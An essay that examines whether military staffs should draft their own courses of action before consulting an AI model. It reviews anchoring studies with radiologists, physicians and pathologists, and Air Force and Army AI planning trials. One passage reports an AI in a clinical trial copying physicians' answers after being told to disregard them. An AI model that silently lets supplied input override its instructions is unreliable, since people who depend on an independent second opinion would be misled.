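It is less clear how firmly people hold on to their first option. After a few minutes' thought, Raab and colleagues' chess players kept their first move as their final choice only 37 percent of the time. They kept it more often in strategic positions (47 percent) than in tactical ones (28 percent), and planning a river crossing is probably more like the strategic positions. A chess player alone at a screen also has no colleagues to persuade and doesn't lose face by changing a move, unlike an officer who has just briefed a plan to the commander.

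The Leavenworth staff readily abandoned a plan when a new order forced drastic changes, and observers saw no sign that they were attached to it. Unlike a rival draft from a model, however, a new order permits everyone to start again. In every planning round, the staff also insisted on an optional exercise called a premortem, in which planners suppose that their plan has failed and explain why. They held it earlier each time, and most found it useful, though nobody counted the flaws it caught.

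As another safeguard, Thunholm suggested in 2000 that a small separate group in the staff sketch its own picture of what the unit had to achieve, without seeing the first group's version, so that the commander could learn from both. He allowed staffs to skip this step under severe time pressure. A withheld model draft is similar, but the model replaces the second group and needs only seconds, so a hurried staff has less reason to skip it. The staff still has to read the second version with an open mind, which is harder after spending an hour on the first than after spending 15 minutes.

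### What fits in a short draft

The Marine Corps Association's guide to planning a battalion attack includes sample COAs of under a hundred words. Each names the form of attack, the main effort and its objective, the supporting attacks and the reserve, and gives a purpose for most of these. The brigade could describe its southern crossing just as briefly. One battalion feints at the highway, another secures the far bank in the south, and the third, the main effort, passes through and takes the ridge from the side. The decisive point, the event on which the rest depends, is getting the bridge up by midnight. The biggest risk is that the farm track fails under the bridging trucks.

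An officer can write that in a few minutes, and any line of it can conflict with a model's draft. If the model's draft puts the main effort at the highway, the staff has a specific disagreement to settle and has already written down the reason for its own choice.

A draft this short has no room for synchronization, meaning who does what at the same moment and what has to happen first. Pitts describes a night attack in which four companies were to follow one route into a town. Nobody had decided which would go first until a company commander asked at the end of the rehearsal. In another exercise, a British commander issued an order that stated only his intent. His two tank companies attacked energetically but didn't support each other, and the enemy defeated them one after the other. Logistics has the same problem. For example, mortars can run out of ammunition because no one has decided when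 the resupply should move. If staffs find these problems at all, they usually find them in the wargame.

American planners may be especially quick to give up a draft that leaves out this detail. Rasmussen, Sieck and Smart interviewed 14 experienced American and British planners about what makes a good plan. The Americans emphasized specifying actions in enough detail to synchronize them, while the British cared more about whether the plan held together as a whole. Next to a model's draft that includes timings and supply points, a staff draft consisting of a paragraph and an arrow will look unfinished, even if it chooses the better crossing. The staff can make the comparison fairer by first having someone cut the model's draft down to the same few lines, covering the crossing site, main effort, decisive point and biggest risk.

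## Experiments on whether the person or the AI judges first

No published experiment appears to compare military staffs that draft courses of action before consulting a language model with staffs that consult the model first. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people read X-rays, diagnosed patients, predicted loan defaults or wrote down ideas with an AI's help, and some gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Any conclusion about military planning is an inference from that work.

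Most of these researchers wanted to know whether answering first reduces overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice. But a person can avoid overreliance completely by ignoring the AI, so the results mean little unless the researchers also counted how often people rejected correct advice.

### Catching wrong advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions on 199 online workers. From pictures of meals, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. The researchers programmed a simulated AI to suggest the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some versions of the task showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. In the cognitive forcing versions, workers had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, or had to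 wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. One version had no AI.

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, workers who saw the suggestion from the start followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for workers under the three forcing functions. The first group found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, and the second group 27 percent. Workers without AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing functions undid only part of the damage from bad advice.

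Across all the meals, the forcing functions made almost no difference to accuracy. Workers found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with them, 56 percent with AI but no forcing functions, and 42 percent without AI. Those averages imply that the forcing functions lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72 percent to 67 percent.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment couldn't show that answering first works better than the other two. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people who wait form their own guess and then check the AI's explanation against it. If so, a staff might get part of the benefit just by thinking about the river for a few minutes before anyone opens the model's draft.

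Workers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit also depended on the user. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

Two years earlier, Green and Chen (2019) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a criminal defendant would be rearrested or miss court before trial, and 732 people to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Everyone judged 40 cases. Some worked alone and some saw an algorithm's estimate. Others saw that estimate already filled in on the answer form, with an explanation, or followed by the true outcome. Another group made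 an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then estimated again.

The people who estimated first gave the most accurate final answers in both settings. They did better than the people given the filled-in form, which is the closest parallel to handing a staff a finished draft to correct. But the gains were small. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 1 and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.75, participants in the defendant task averaged 0.768 and the algorithm 0.803. In every arrangement, people couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm were, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate.

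### Rejecting good advice

The participants in these studies were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, doing their normal job. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and displayed a red flag if that confidence was 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

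The flags clearly influenced the radiologists who saw them from the start. A confidence score of 59 percent is nearly the same evidence for a finding as a score of 61 percent, but only the higher score produces a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20 percent of the findings just below the cutoff and 48 percent of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25 and 40 percent.

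Answering first lowered agreement with the AI whether the AI was right or wrong. The clearest comparison uses findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because their correct answers are the most certain. When the AI was right about these findings, 96 percent of diagnoses made with the AI in view agreed with it, compared with 94 percent of those made first. When it was wrong, the figures were 38 and 34 percent. With so few radiologists, both gaps are close to what chance could produce, but they are in the same direction as the result for the flags.

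The AI was right on 94 percent of all findings, so the small loss on good advice occurred far more often than the somewhat larger gain on bad advice. The radiologists who saw the AI at once were right 91 percent of the time and the others 90 percent. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone. The better order therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, and a staff needs that error rate to calculate a break-even point.

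The order hardly mattered for life-threatening findings in animals. When the AI flagged one, radiologists included it in 67 percent of their diagnoses if they saw the flag at once and 65 percent if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested again. If it holds for planners, a staff might examine the model's crossing site closely but accept its placement of the aid station without checking it.

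The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 percent of the ones that conflicted with the AI. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for radiologists who had seen the AI from the start. They found the AI useful on 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent in the other group. A planner who behaved like this would sketch a southern crossing, read the model's northern one, and usually keep the southern one.

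Physicians in a later trial were much more willing to revise. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose within an hour, with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Twenty-seven physicians could consult the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as medical databases, then gave the AI both the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers.

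Order made no significant difference to the overall score. Physicians who consulted the AI first averaged 85 percent. Those who answered first averaged 82 percent after consulting it, up from 75 percent before. But the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 8 points in favor of consulting the AI first to 2 points in favor of answering first.

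Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that would have changed a patient's treatment. The difference was statistically significant and is the strongest result here against drafting first. The AI was very good at these cases, averaging 87 percent on its own, so physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. A military staff could expect the same benefit only if its model were as good at planning river crossings as this AI was at these cases.

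The physicians still learned from the AI after answering first. After they read its response, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have revised more than the radiologists partly because of how the AI presented its advice. The radiologists saw flags and percentages, while the physicians saw a table that combined both sets of diagnoses, marked where they agreed, and gave arguments for and against each. A staff could lay out its own COA and the model's in the same way, though no one has tested how much of the difference in revisions came from the table.

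The trial also showed that the AI could anchor on the physicians' answers, even though the researchers had told it to disregard what the physicians thought. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received the physician's answers along with the case, and 3 percent of the time when it had received only the case.

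This is a good reason for a staff that wants a second opinion to get the model's draft early and withhold it, rather than request one later. Telling the model to ignore a sketch that planners have pasted into the request doesn't work reliably.

### Influence on options nobody recommended

Most of these experiments count how often people accept or reject the AI's answer. That count leaves out people who take the answer and change it, as a staff normally does with a draft course of action.

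Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the falling blood pressure it causes with fluids and with drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The researchers arranged the possible treatments on a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the amount of the drugs along the other. Five sepsis experts rated every option. Then 228 critical care physicians made decisions on up to six difficult cases, with AI advice on all but one.

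Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid. The advice was often poor. Always following the single recommendation would have led physicians to a best-rated treatment only 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose a best-rated treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for physicians without AI, although that difference might be due to chance.

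They managed this partly by moving to a neighboring square on the grid. When the single recommendation was poor, the share of physicians who chose a treatment next to it rose from 25.5 percent without AI to 38.8 percent with AI. When the recommendation was good, that share fell from 48.7 to 21.3 percent. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. Some physicians wrote that the recommendation made them look at the patient again. But physicians also chose the recommended treatment itself much more often than they would have on their own, and this effect was about as strong for poor advice as for good.

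Adaptation worked because a good treatment was often one step away from a bad one. In the river example, though, the southern site needs a different scheme, so small improvements to a northern plan will never produce it. An independent draft seems most useful when the good options are far apart, and least useful when a staff can turn a poor plan into a good one by adjusting it.

Seeing more options from the AI didn't clearly help physicians. Those who saw two or three chose a best-rated treatment 47.9 percent of the time, almost the same as without AI, and they tended to choose from the list whether its options were good or bad. A staff that asks a model for three COAs may therefore be less protected from bad advice than it expects. The experiment did not vary whether the physicians or the AI judged first, so it can't show what the physicians would have done if they had written down a treatment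 before seeing the AI's options.

### Open-ended work

Drafting a COA is more like writing or design than diagnosis, because the staff has to produce options before choosing one. There is less research on how going first or second to the AI affects this kind of work, and it measures variety more often than quality.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people online for ideas to support a health claim, such as the claim that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could use it. The people who wrote first ended with more ideas, and their ideas had less in common with the model's. They also felt more ownership of the result and more confidence in their own creativity.

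The study's design partly explains these results. People can't copy ideas from a model they haven't seen, so their first three ideas were bound to be more independent. Someone who already has three ideas when the model appears will also tend to finish with more than someone who starts from nothing. But a staff drafts first to get that independence. The bigger weakness is that the researchers told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were true, while a COA has to work on the ground, however original it is.

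Participants could keep both their own ideas and the model's, so the experiment couldn't test whether ownership makes people defend their ideas against better ones. A brigade that can build a bridge at only one site has to choose between its own idea and the model's.

Earlier research on creativity gave mixed results. Qin and colleagues cite Kohn and Smith, who found that people who saw others' ideas while brainstorming produced a narrower range of their own, but also other studies where early examples made people more creative. They also cite a study by McGuire and others in which people who wrote together with an AI produced more original work than people who only edited its text. This suggests that a staff should do more than edit an AI's text, but drafting first is not the only way to do that.

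A person can write first and still leave most of the work to the model. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants began with an idea of their own in both the person-led and model-led versions of the experiment. In the model-led version, a word limit kept that idea short so that the model did most of the creative development. Because everyone started alone, comparing those versions can't show what effect starting alone has. A staff could easily follow the model-led pattern by accident. If it writes two lines about a southern crossing and asks the model to turn them into a COA, it has drafted first but left most of the decisions to the model.

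### Time pressure

Most of these experiments set no tight deadline for each answer, so a hurried staff may rely on the model more than the participants did. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of a deadline on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. In each session, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

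The researchers measured reliance as the fraction of the distance between an expert's first answer and the AI's that the expert then moved. If an expert first said 20 percent, the AI's estimate was 40 and the expert then said 30, the score was 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In a statistical model of the same answers, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

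These changes are modest, and the scores probably overstate anchoring. The experts gave their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so some would have answered differently the second time even without an AI. When the AI was accurate, an expert who looked more carefully would also have moved toward its estimate. Neither problem obviously explains why reliance rose under the countdown, so the comparison between hurried and unhurried judgments is more trustworthy than either score alone.

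The worst kind of error, in which wrong advice overturned a correct answer, occurred in about 7 percent of judgments with or without the countdown. But the experts' estimates in these cases missed by an average of 28 percentage points when they were hurried, compared with 19 when they had more time. Each average is based on only 19 judgments. If the same pattern held in planning, a hurried staff would accept a bad draft no more often than a staff with more time, but would do less to repair it.

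The AI still helped overall. With the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. Without it, their average error was 13.6 points alone and 11.7 with the AI. A staff short of time may be right to rely somewhat more on a model if the model is good. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which suggests that a brigade with inexperienced planners has more reason to worry about anchoring.

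More time also seems to help people move away from an anchor. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class and told them that an AI was 85 percent accurate. The workers then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction always in view, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight students, the researchers secretly reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases in which a trained worker had a fair chance of noticing. Workers disagreed with these false predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25.

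On the other students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10 percent of the time, however long they had, so the extra time did not make them more suspicious of everything. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people who also saw the AI's confidence were better at rejecting wrong predictions made with low confidence. A staff could likewise spend its time on the parts of a draft where the model's confidence is lowest, if the model can identify them.

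Rastogi and colleagues also describe anchoring mathematically. In their equation, a rational person multiplies the odds given by their prior opinion, the evidence, and the AI's advice. Suppose a staff has no initial preference between the crossings, the terrain and intelligence reports favor the south by 3 to 1, and the model's record justifies treating its recommendation as 2 to 1 for the north. The staff should then favor the south by 3 to 2. Anchoring means giving the model's advice too much weight, which the equation represents by raising the odds for that advice to a power greater than one. With a power of two, the 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, and the staff favors the north by 4 to 3.

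In the same equation, attachment to one's first idea appears as too much weight on the prior opinion, which roughly fits the radiologists who answered first.

It isn't clear whether a staff should spend 20 spare minutes drafting before it sees the model's COA or examining that COA afterward. Rastogi and colleagues always showed the AI's prediction first, so their result supports more time for review as much as it supports an independent draft. Some evidence suggests that an anchor's position matters in itself. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 289 people estimated facts such as the length of the Nile. An obviously wrong number pulled their estimates more strongly when it came before some background information than when it came after.

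The size of that effect is uncertain. Wu and colleagues report it as 0.52 standard deviations, but their averages and spreads imply about 0.8. The numbers used in the experiment were also arbitrary and did not come from an AI that might be right. The experiment supports having a staff read the mission analysis before the model's draft, but it does not show how much this would help.

Answering first also takes time, but less than one might expect. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order, perhaps because those who answered first barely looked at the AI afterward. Those radiologists still rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work. Everett and colleagues' physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they consulted the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who hadn't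 followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds, about 15 percent, and made it statistically significant. Qin and colleagues' participants averaged 711 seconds when they wrote first and 575 when they didn't, but individual times varied so much that this difference could also be due to chance.

### From single judgments to a staff's plan

The longest of these tasks took about 12 minutes, while a brigade on a 24-hour timeline has 96 minutes for COA development. Longer work gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but also more time to build on it. A radiologist who accepts a false flag makes one wrong diagnosis that doesn't carry over to the next finding, whereas a staff that accepts the model's crossing site builds the rest of its plan around it. Anchoring could therefore be worse in planning, but none of the experiments followed people through a chain of connected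 decisions.

People also worked alone in these experiments. A staff has an intelligence officer, an engineer and a logistician who know different things, and any of them might object to the model's draft, which could make a staff harder to anchor than one person. But if the operations officer likes the draft, the others may go along with it, and the staff loses their independent opinions. Experiments on individuals can't show which happens more often. They also can't show whether four officers should each write a few lines privately before they talk, or whether one shared draft is enough.

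Researchers could count errors because they knew the right answer or at least had a panel's rating of every option. A COA has no such standard to check against, and even after a battle, nobody knows how the rejected plan would have gone. The sepsis cases are the most similar to COAs, since experts had to rate treatments that might all be defensible, and physicians without AI chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per case. As with the chess players, disagreement alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

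The quality of the first answer matters too. The radiologists and physicians who answered first gave complete answers in a format they used every day. A hurried staff's draft would be much rougher than the model's, so planners might abandon it more readily than the radiologists abandoned their diagnoses. That would reduce underreliance on the model but waste the time spent on the draft.

The advice also differs. Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI designed to make mistakes, Green and Chen used a simple statistical model, and the physicians used a language model that is now old. The sepsis system did better than doctors' original decisions across nearly 7,000 past patients, but its advantage disappeared in the complicated cases. The numbers from these experiments can't be applied to a current model's COAs without separate evidence of how accurate those COAs are. A model could also be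 reliable on ordinary crossings but poor on the unusual one for which a staff most wants help.

A staff college could answer much of this with one exercise. Twenty or more student staffs would each plan the same river crossing with a draft from a language model. Half of the drafts would contain a serious flaw, such as a bridge on banks that can't support it. Among both the staffs with flawed drafts and those with sound ones, half would write their own course of action for 20 minutes before opening the draft, and the others would spend those 20 minutes reviewing it. Instructors who didn't know which staffs had written their own first would count how many staffs caught the flaw and how many rejected a sound draft, and would record how late each order was.

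## Timed trials of AI planners

Most published trials of AI planners timed only the drafting. Before a brigade can use a model's plan to cross a river, the staff also has to check it for mistakes, such as a bridge on soft banks, and the people who will carry it out have to understand it well enough to change it when something goes wrong. A staff that drafts by hand does some of this work as it goes. For example, the engineer who picked the crossing site already knows the ground around it. A staff that starts from a model's draft has to do more of the checking and learning afterward, so it saves less time than the difference in drafting speed suggests.

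The best-known trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Battle managers plan in minutes and work on much narrower problems than a brigade does.

### DASH-2

DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews match weapons to targets by hand, then built software to help them. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, said that people made three COAs in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in roughly eight seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per COA. The Air Force had claimed only a sevenfold gain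 in DASH-1 a few months earlier, so the speedup evidently depends a lot on the task and the tool.

Claude also said that the software's COAs weren't all viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy. "Hallucination" usually means that a model has made something up, but here the software had failed to account for the weather. A staff can catch an invented unit by looking it up, but they will catch an omission like this only if somebody knows that cloud interferes with infrared sensors and thinks to ask about the weather. A brigade would face the same difficulty with a sensible-looking plan for the southern crossing that ignored the soft banks.

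Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account, was more favorable and put the software's accuracy on par with human performance. Both accounts can be right, because people also propose plans that don't work, but the Air Force published no error rate for the people in DASH-2. The only rate it gave for software came from a case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a staff that picked a COA without checking it would have a 30 percent chance of getting a bad one.

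Henley also reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which would take an officer five hours to read at one minute each. In practice, people would look only at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so they would be relying on its ranking as well as its solutions.

Even ten COAs take a while to check. People needed 5 minutes and 20 seconds to make a COA themselves, so an officer who spends longer than that checking one made by the software saves no time on it. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, but the eight seconds covers only the software's part of the work.

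### DASH-3

In September 2025, the Air Force gave American, Canadian and British crews harder problems in DASH-3, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's options were viable.

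The 97 percent comes from one company's tool, and the Air Force published no rates for the others. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team that runs the trials, explained part of that tool's success in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Crews and software teams all received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data before the experiment. This company put the data into a uniform format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. Ohlund didn't say how long that took. A brigade that receives its order at 8:00 p.m. would have to do any such work within its 8 hours.

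The Air Force also deliberately made the test hard for the crews. They had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, under stress, with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. One enlisted airman had two years of training and no experience in electronic warfare. People often forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing papers, while the best software retained all of it.

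For these reasons, 48 percent is probably too low for planners on a problem they have trained for. But a tired brigade staff planning its first opposed river crossing is also under stress and short of experience. If half of its quick drafts were unsound, many of its disagreements with a model would come from its own mistakes. This is a real argument against spending scarce time on an independent draft, and DASH-3 is the only trial here that quantifies it.

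DASH-3 doesn't show that the software had learned to allow for cloud. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the people running the experiment introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but a plan can leave out the weather without stating anything false.

1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said they were a good foundation to build on. Nguyen came to trust the software more as a result. Building on the software's output is the model-first approach, where anchoring would be expected. The published results don't show how often crews departed from the software's first suggestion, or whether they would have done better by sketching their own first.

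Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps his team considers necessary for a plan people can execute.

The Air Force hasn't explained how the tools worked. Some may have been language models, since Ohlund discussed the risks of those. Others may have been programs that search combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes, which would more easily explain the 300 solutions per problem in DASH-2. A staff therefore can't assume that a language model drafting a brigade's river crossing would have a 3 percent error rate.

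### Timing a whole task

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three steps in a larger experiment called MASH. The software suggested what a crew could do about a target, ranked the capabilities for doing it, and built courses of action around the best matches. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, the team finished five or six in the same time, or one every 8 to 12 minutes.

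Sochia's figure is more useful to a staff than the eight seconds in DASH-2 because it covers finished taskings, which presumably includes the time people spent reading and choosing. The gain is also much smaller, at five or six times. If the software needed about a minute per tasking, people spent another 7 to 11 minutes on each.

However, this is one officer's estimate, and the team had practiced for a week before it used the software to go faster. The researcher who led MASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory saw a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of COAs in the second week, after developers had changed the software based on the crews' comments. The crews' extra practice may also explain some of the increase. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that data analysis was still under way, and he gave no viability rate. The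 crews clearly got faster, but it isn't known how many of their extra plans were sound.

The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force should have good timing data. The article includes no times or validity rates. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make them more like choosing between two crossing sites.

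### Mission analysis and the 36 percent claim

Thunderforge is a project to bring AI planning tools to joint headquarters. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, had awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI. The system also uses Lattice, a software platform from the defense company Anduril, and language models from Microsoft. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were due to get it first.

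The most widely repeated figure about Thunderforge, a 36 percent saving in time, comes from its vendor, Scale AI. The company's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an eBook, applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook, applies it only to mission analysis. It reports that a "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished this analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups.

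No report of this test appears to be public, and neither page names the organization. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many teams took part, whether they used Thunderforge itself, how the testers judged quality, or whether the measured time included people checking the output.

On the 24-hour timeline, a 36 percent cut in mission analysis alone would save the brigade 52 minutes, while the same cut in all 8 hours of its planning would save 2 hours and 53 minutes. If only the claim about mission analysis is right, the brigade could write its own 20-minute draft and still have half an hour left. But that claim doesn't show that a model saves any time on the course of action.

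The experiment at the Command and General Staff College found a bigger saving in the same step. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, the 14 students working conventionally took about 5 hours. The two students with AI agents took 2 hours, including one hour setting up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the conventional group used about 70 hours of labor and the AI group used 4.

However, the instructor and student who wrote up the experiment rated the AI team's briefing as only 60 percent equivalent to the conventional one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The intelligence section, which needed the most graphics, reached only 30 percent. Some risk assessments were missing because nobody had told the agents to include them. The 2 hours don't include time to fix these gaps. Only one team used each method, so some of the difference could be due to the students.

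### Courses of action for ground forces

Fewer trials have tested what a brigade needs most, a scheme for moving ground units against an enemy. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AIP platform to develop COAs for battalions. They trained a model on military manuals and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it had trouble interpreting data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly. The abstract doesn't report how often these faults occurred or how long anything took.

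The model's inconsistency affects which plan the staff anchors on. If two officers give it the same problem, it may propose a northern crossing to one and an equally polished southern crossing to the other, and the staff starts from whichever it reads first. Running the model several times would at least expose the disagreement. Poor graphics also take up staff time, because somebody has to draw the sketch, but an officer who draws the routes by hand may notice that two battalions are using the same road.

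COA-GPT, the Army system that went to Fort Irwin in 2026, began with a test on a river crossing. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a now very old OpenAI model, a mission, extracts from doctrine, and the positions of all units and four bridges. The model gave each unit one order. The researchers then played the plan out in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

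The model produced COAs in seconds, and Goecks and Waytowich say a final COA takes a few minutes, including the commander's comments. But in the test, those comments were two instructions written in advance. The second was to send only the scouts to one bridge, split most of the other units into two groups and attack the enemy artillery. A real commander would have to read the draft and work out what was wrong with it, and the test didn't measure how long that takes. Scores rose after the comments, so the people who wrote the comments deserve some of the credit for the final plans.

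The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average. That is impressive for a model from 2023, especially since the expert could move units throughout the game. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier AI methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because units kept to their opening orders. The scoring lets one destroyed enemy unit offset one lost friendly unit, a trade many commanders would not accept. The game was also easier than the brigade's problem because the bridges were already standing and nearly all the enemy units stayed in fixed positions.

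COA-GPT's instructions required the model to explain in each draft why the COA was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests for a valid COA. This could make checking harder, because a staff would read the model's argument for the plan before applying the tests itself. To avoid this, someone could withhold the explanation until the staff has finished checking.

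Future trials could use a better design from cyber defense. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 expert teams that had received the same order in an exercise. This design also lets researchers measure how much expert planners disagree with each other. The paper concluded that AI can greatly speed up leaders' planning decisions but that people are still needed in complex operations.

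### Checking and understanding

Here is what each trial timed:

| Trial | Generating a draft | Checking it | Understanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Yes | No | No |
| DASH-3 | Yes | No | No |
| MASH | Only within a whole tasking | Probably, within a whole tasking | No |
| 36 percent claim | Only within mission analysis | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff college experiment | Yes | No | No |
| COA-GPT | Yes | No, only a rough estimate | No |

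Going by drafting time alone, a model would save a brigade about 95 of its 96 minutes for COA development. With the five- or sixfold gain that Sochia reported, the brigade would need 16 to 19 minutes and save a little under 80. The actual saving would probably be smaller still, because a river crossing has more interdependent parts than an air tasking, and an engineer may need more than 19 minutes just to find out whether the banks can support a bridge.

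The time a staff needs to understand a plan is harder to determine. A staff could learn a model's plan during the wargame or the rehearsal, as staffs already do with plans written by a few officers. But those events are mainly for finding faults and practicing, and officers who are still learning the plan will probably find fewer faults in it. A briefing doesn't guarantee understanding either. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need.

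Researchers could measure understanding with little effort. An hour after a staff adopts a plan, they could take away the slides and ask each officer what the third battalion does if the bridge isn't finished by midnight. If staffs that started from a model's draft answered as well as staffs that drafted first, one of the arguments for drafting by hand would be much weaker.

Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try smaller headquarters in which AI produces more of the information and experienced officers coordinate it and take responsibility for it. They warn that a small staff may struggle if it loses a key person or a network link. It may also have too few specialists to check what the software produces. Nobody has published how long that checking takes.

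### Tools that US staffs have now

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. The software continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders, though people still select the targets. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reported concerns about the power and governance of such software. In August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to its GenAI.mil platform for document-heavy planning and logistics work.

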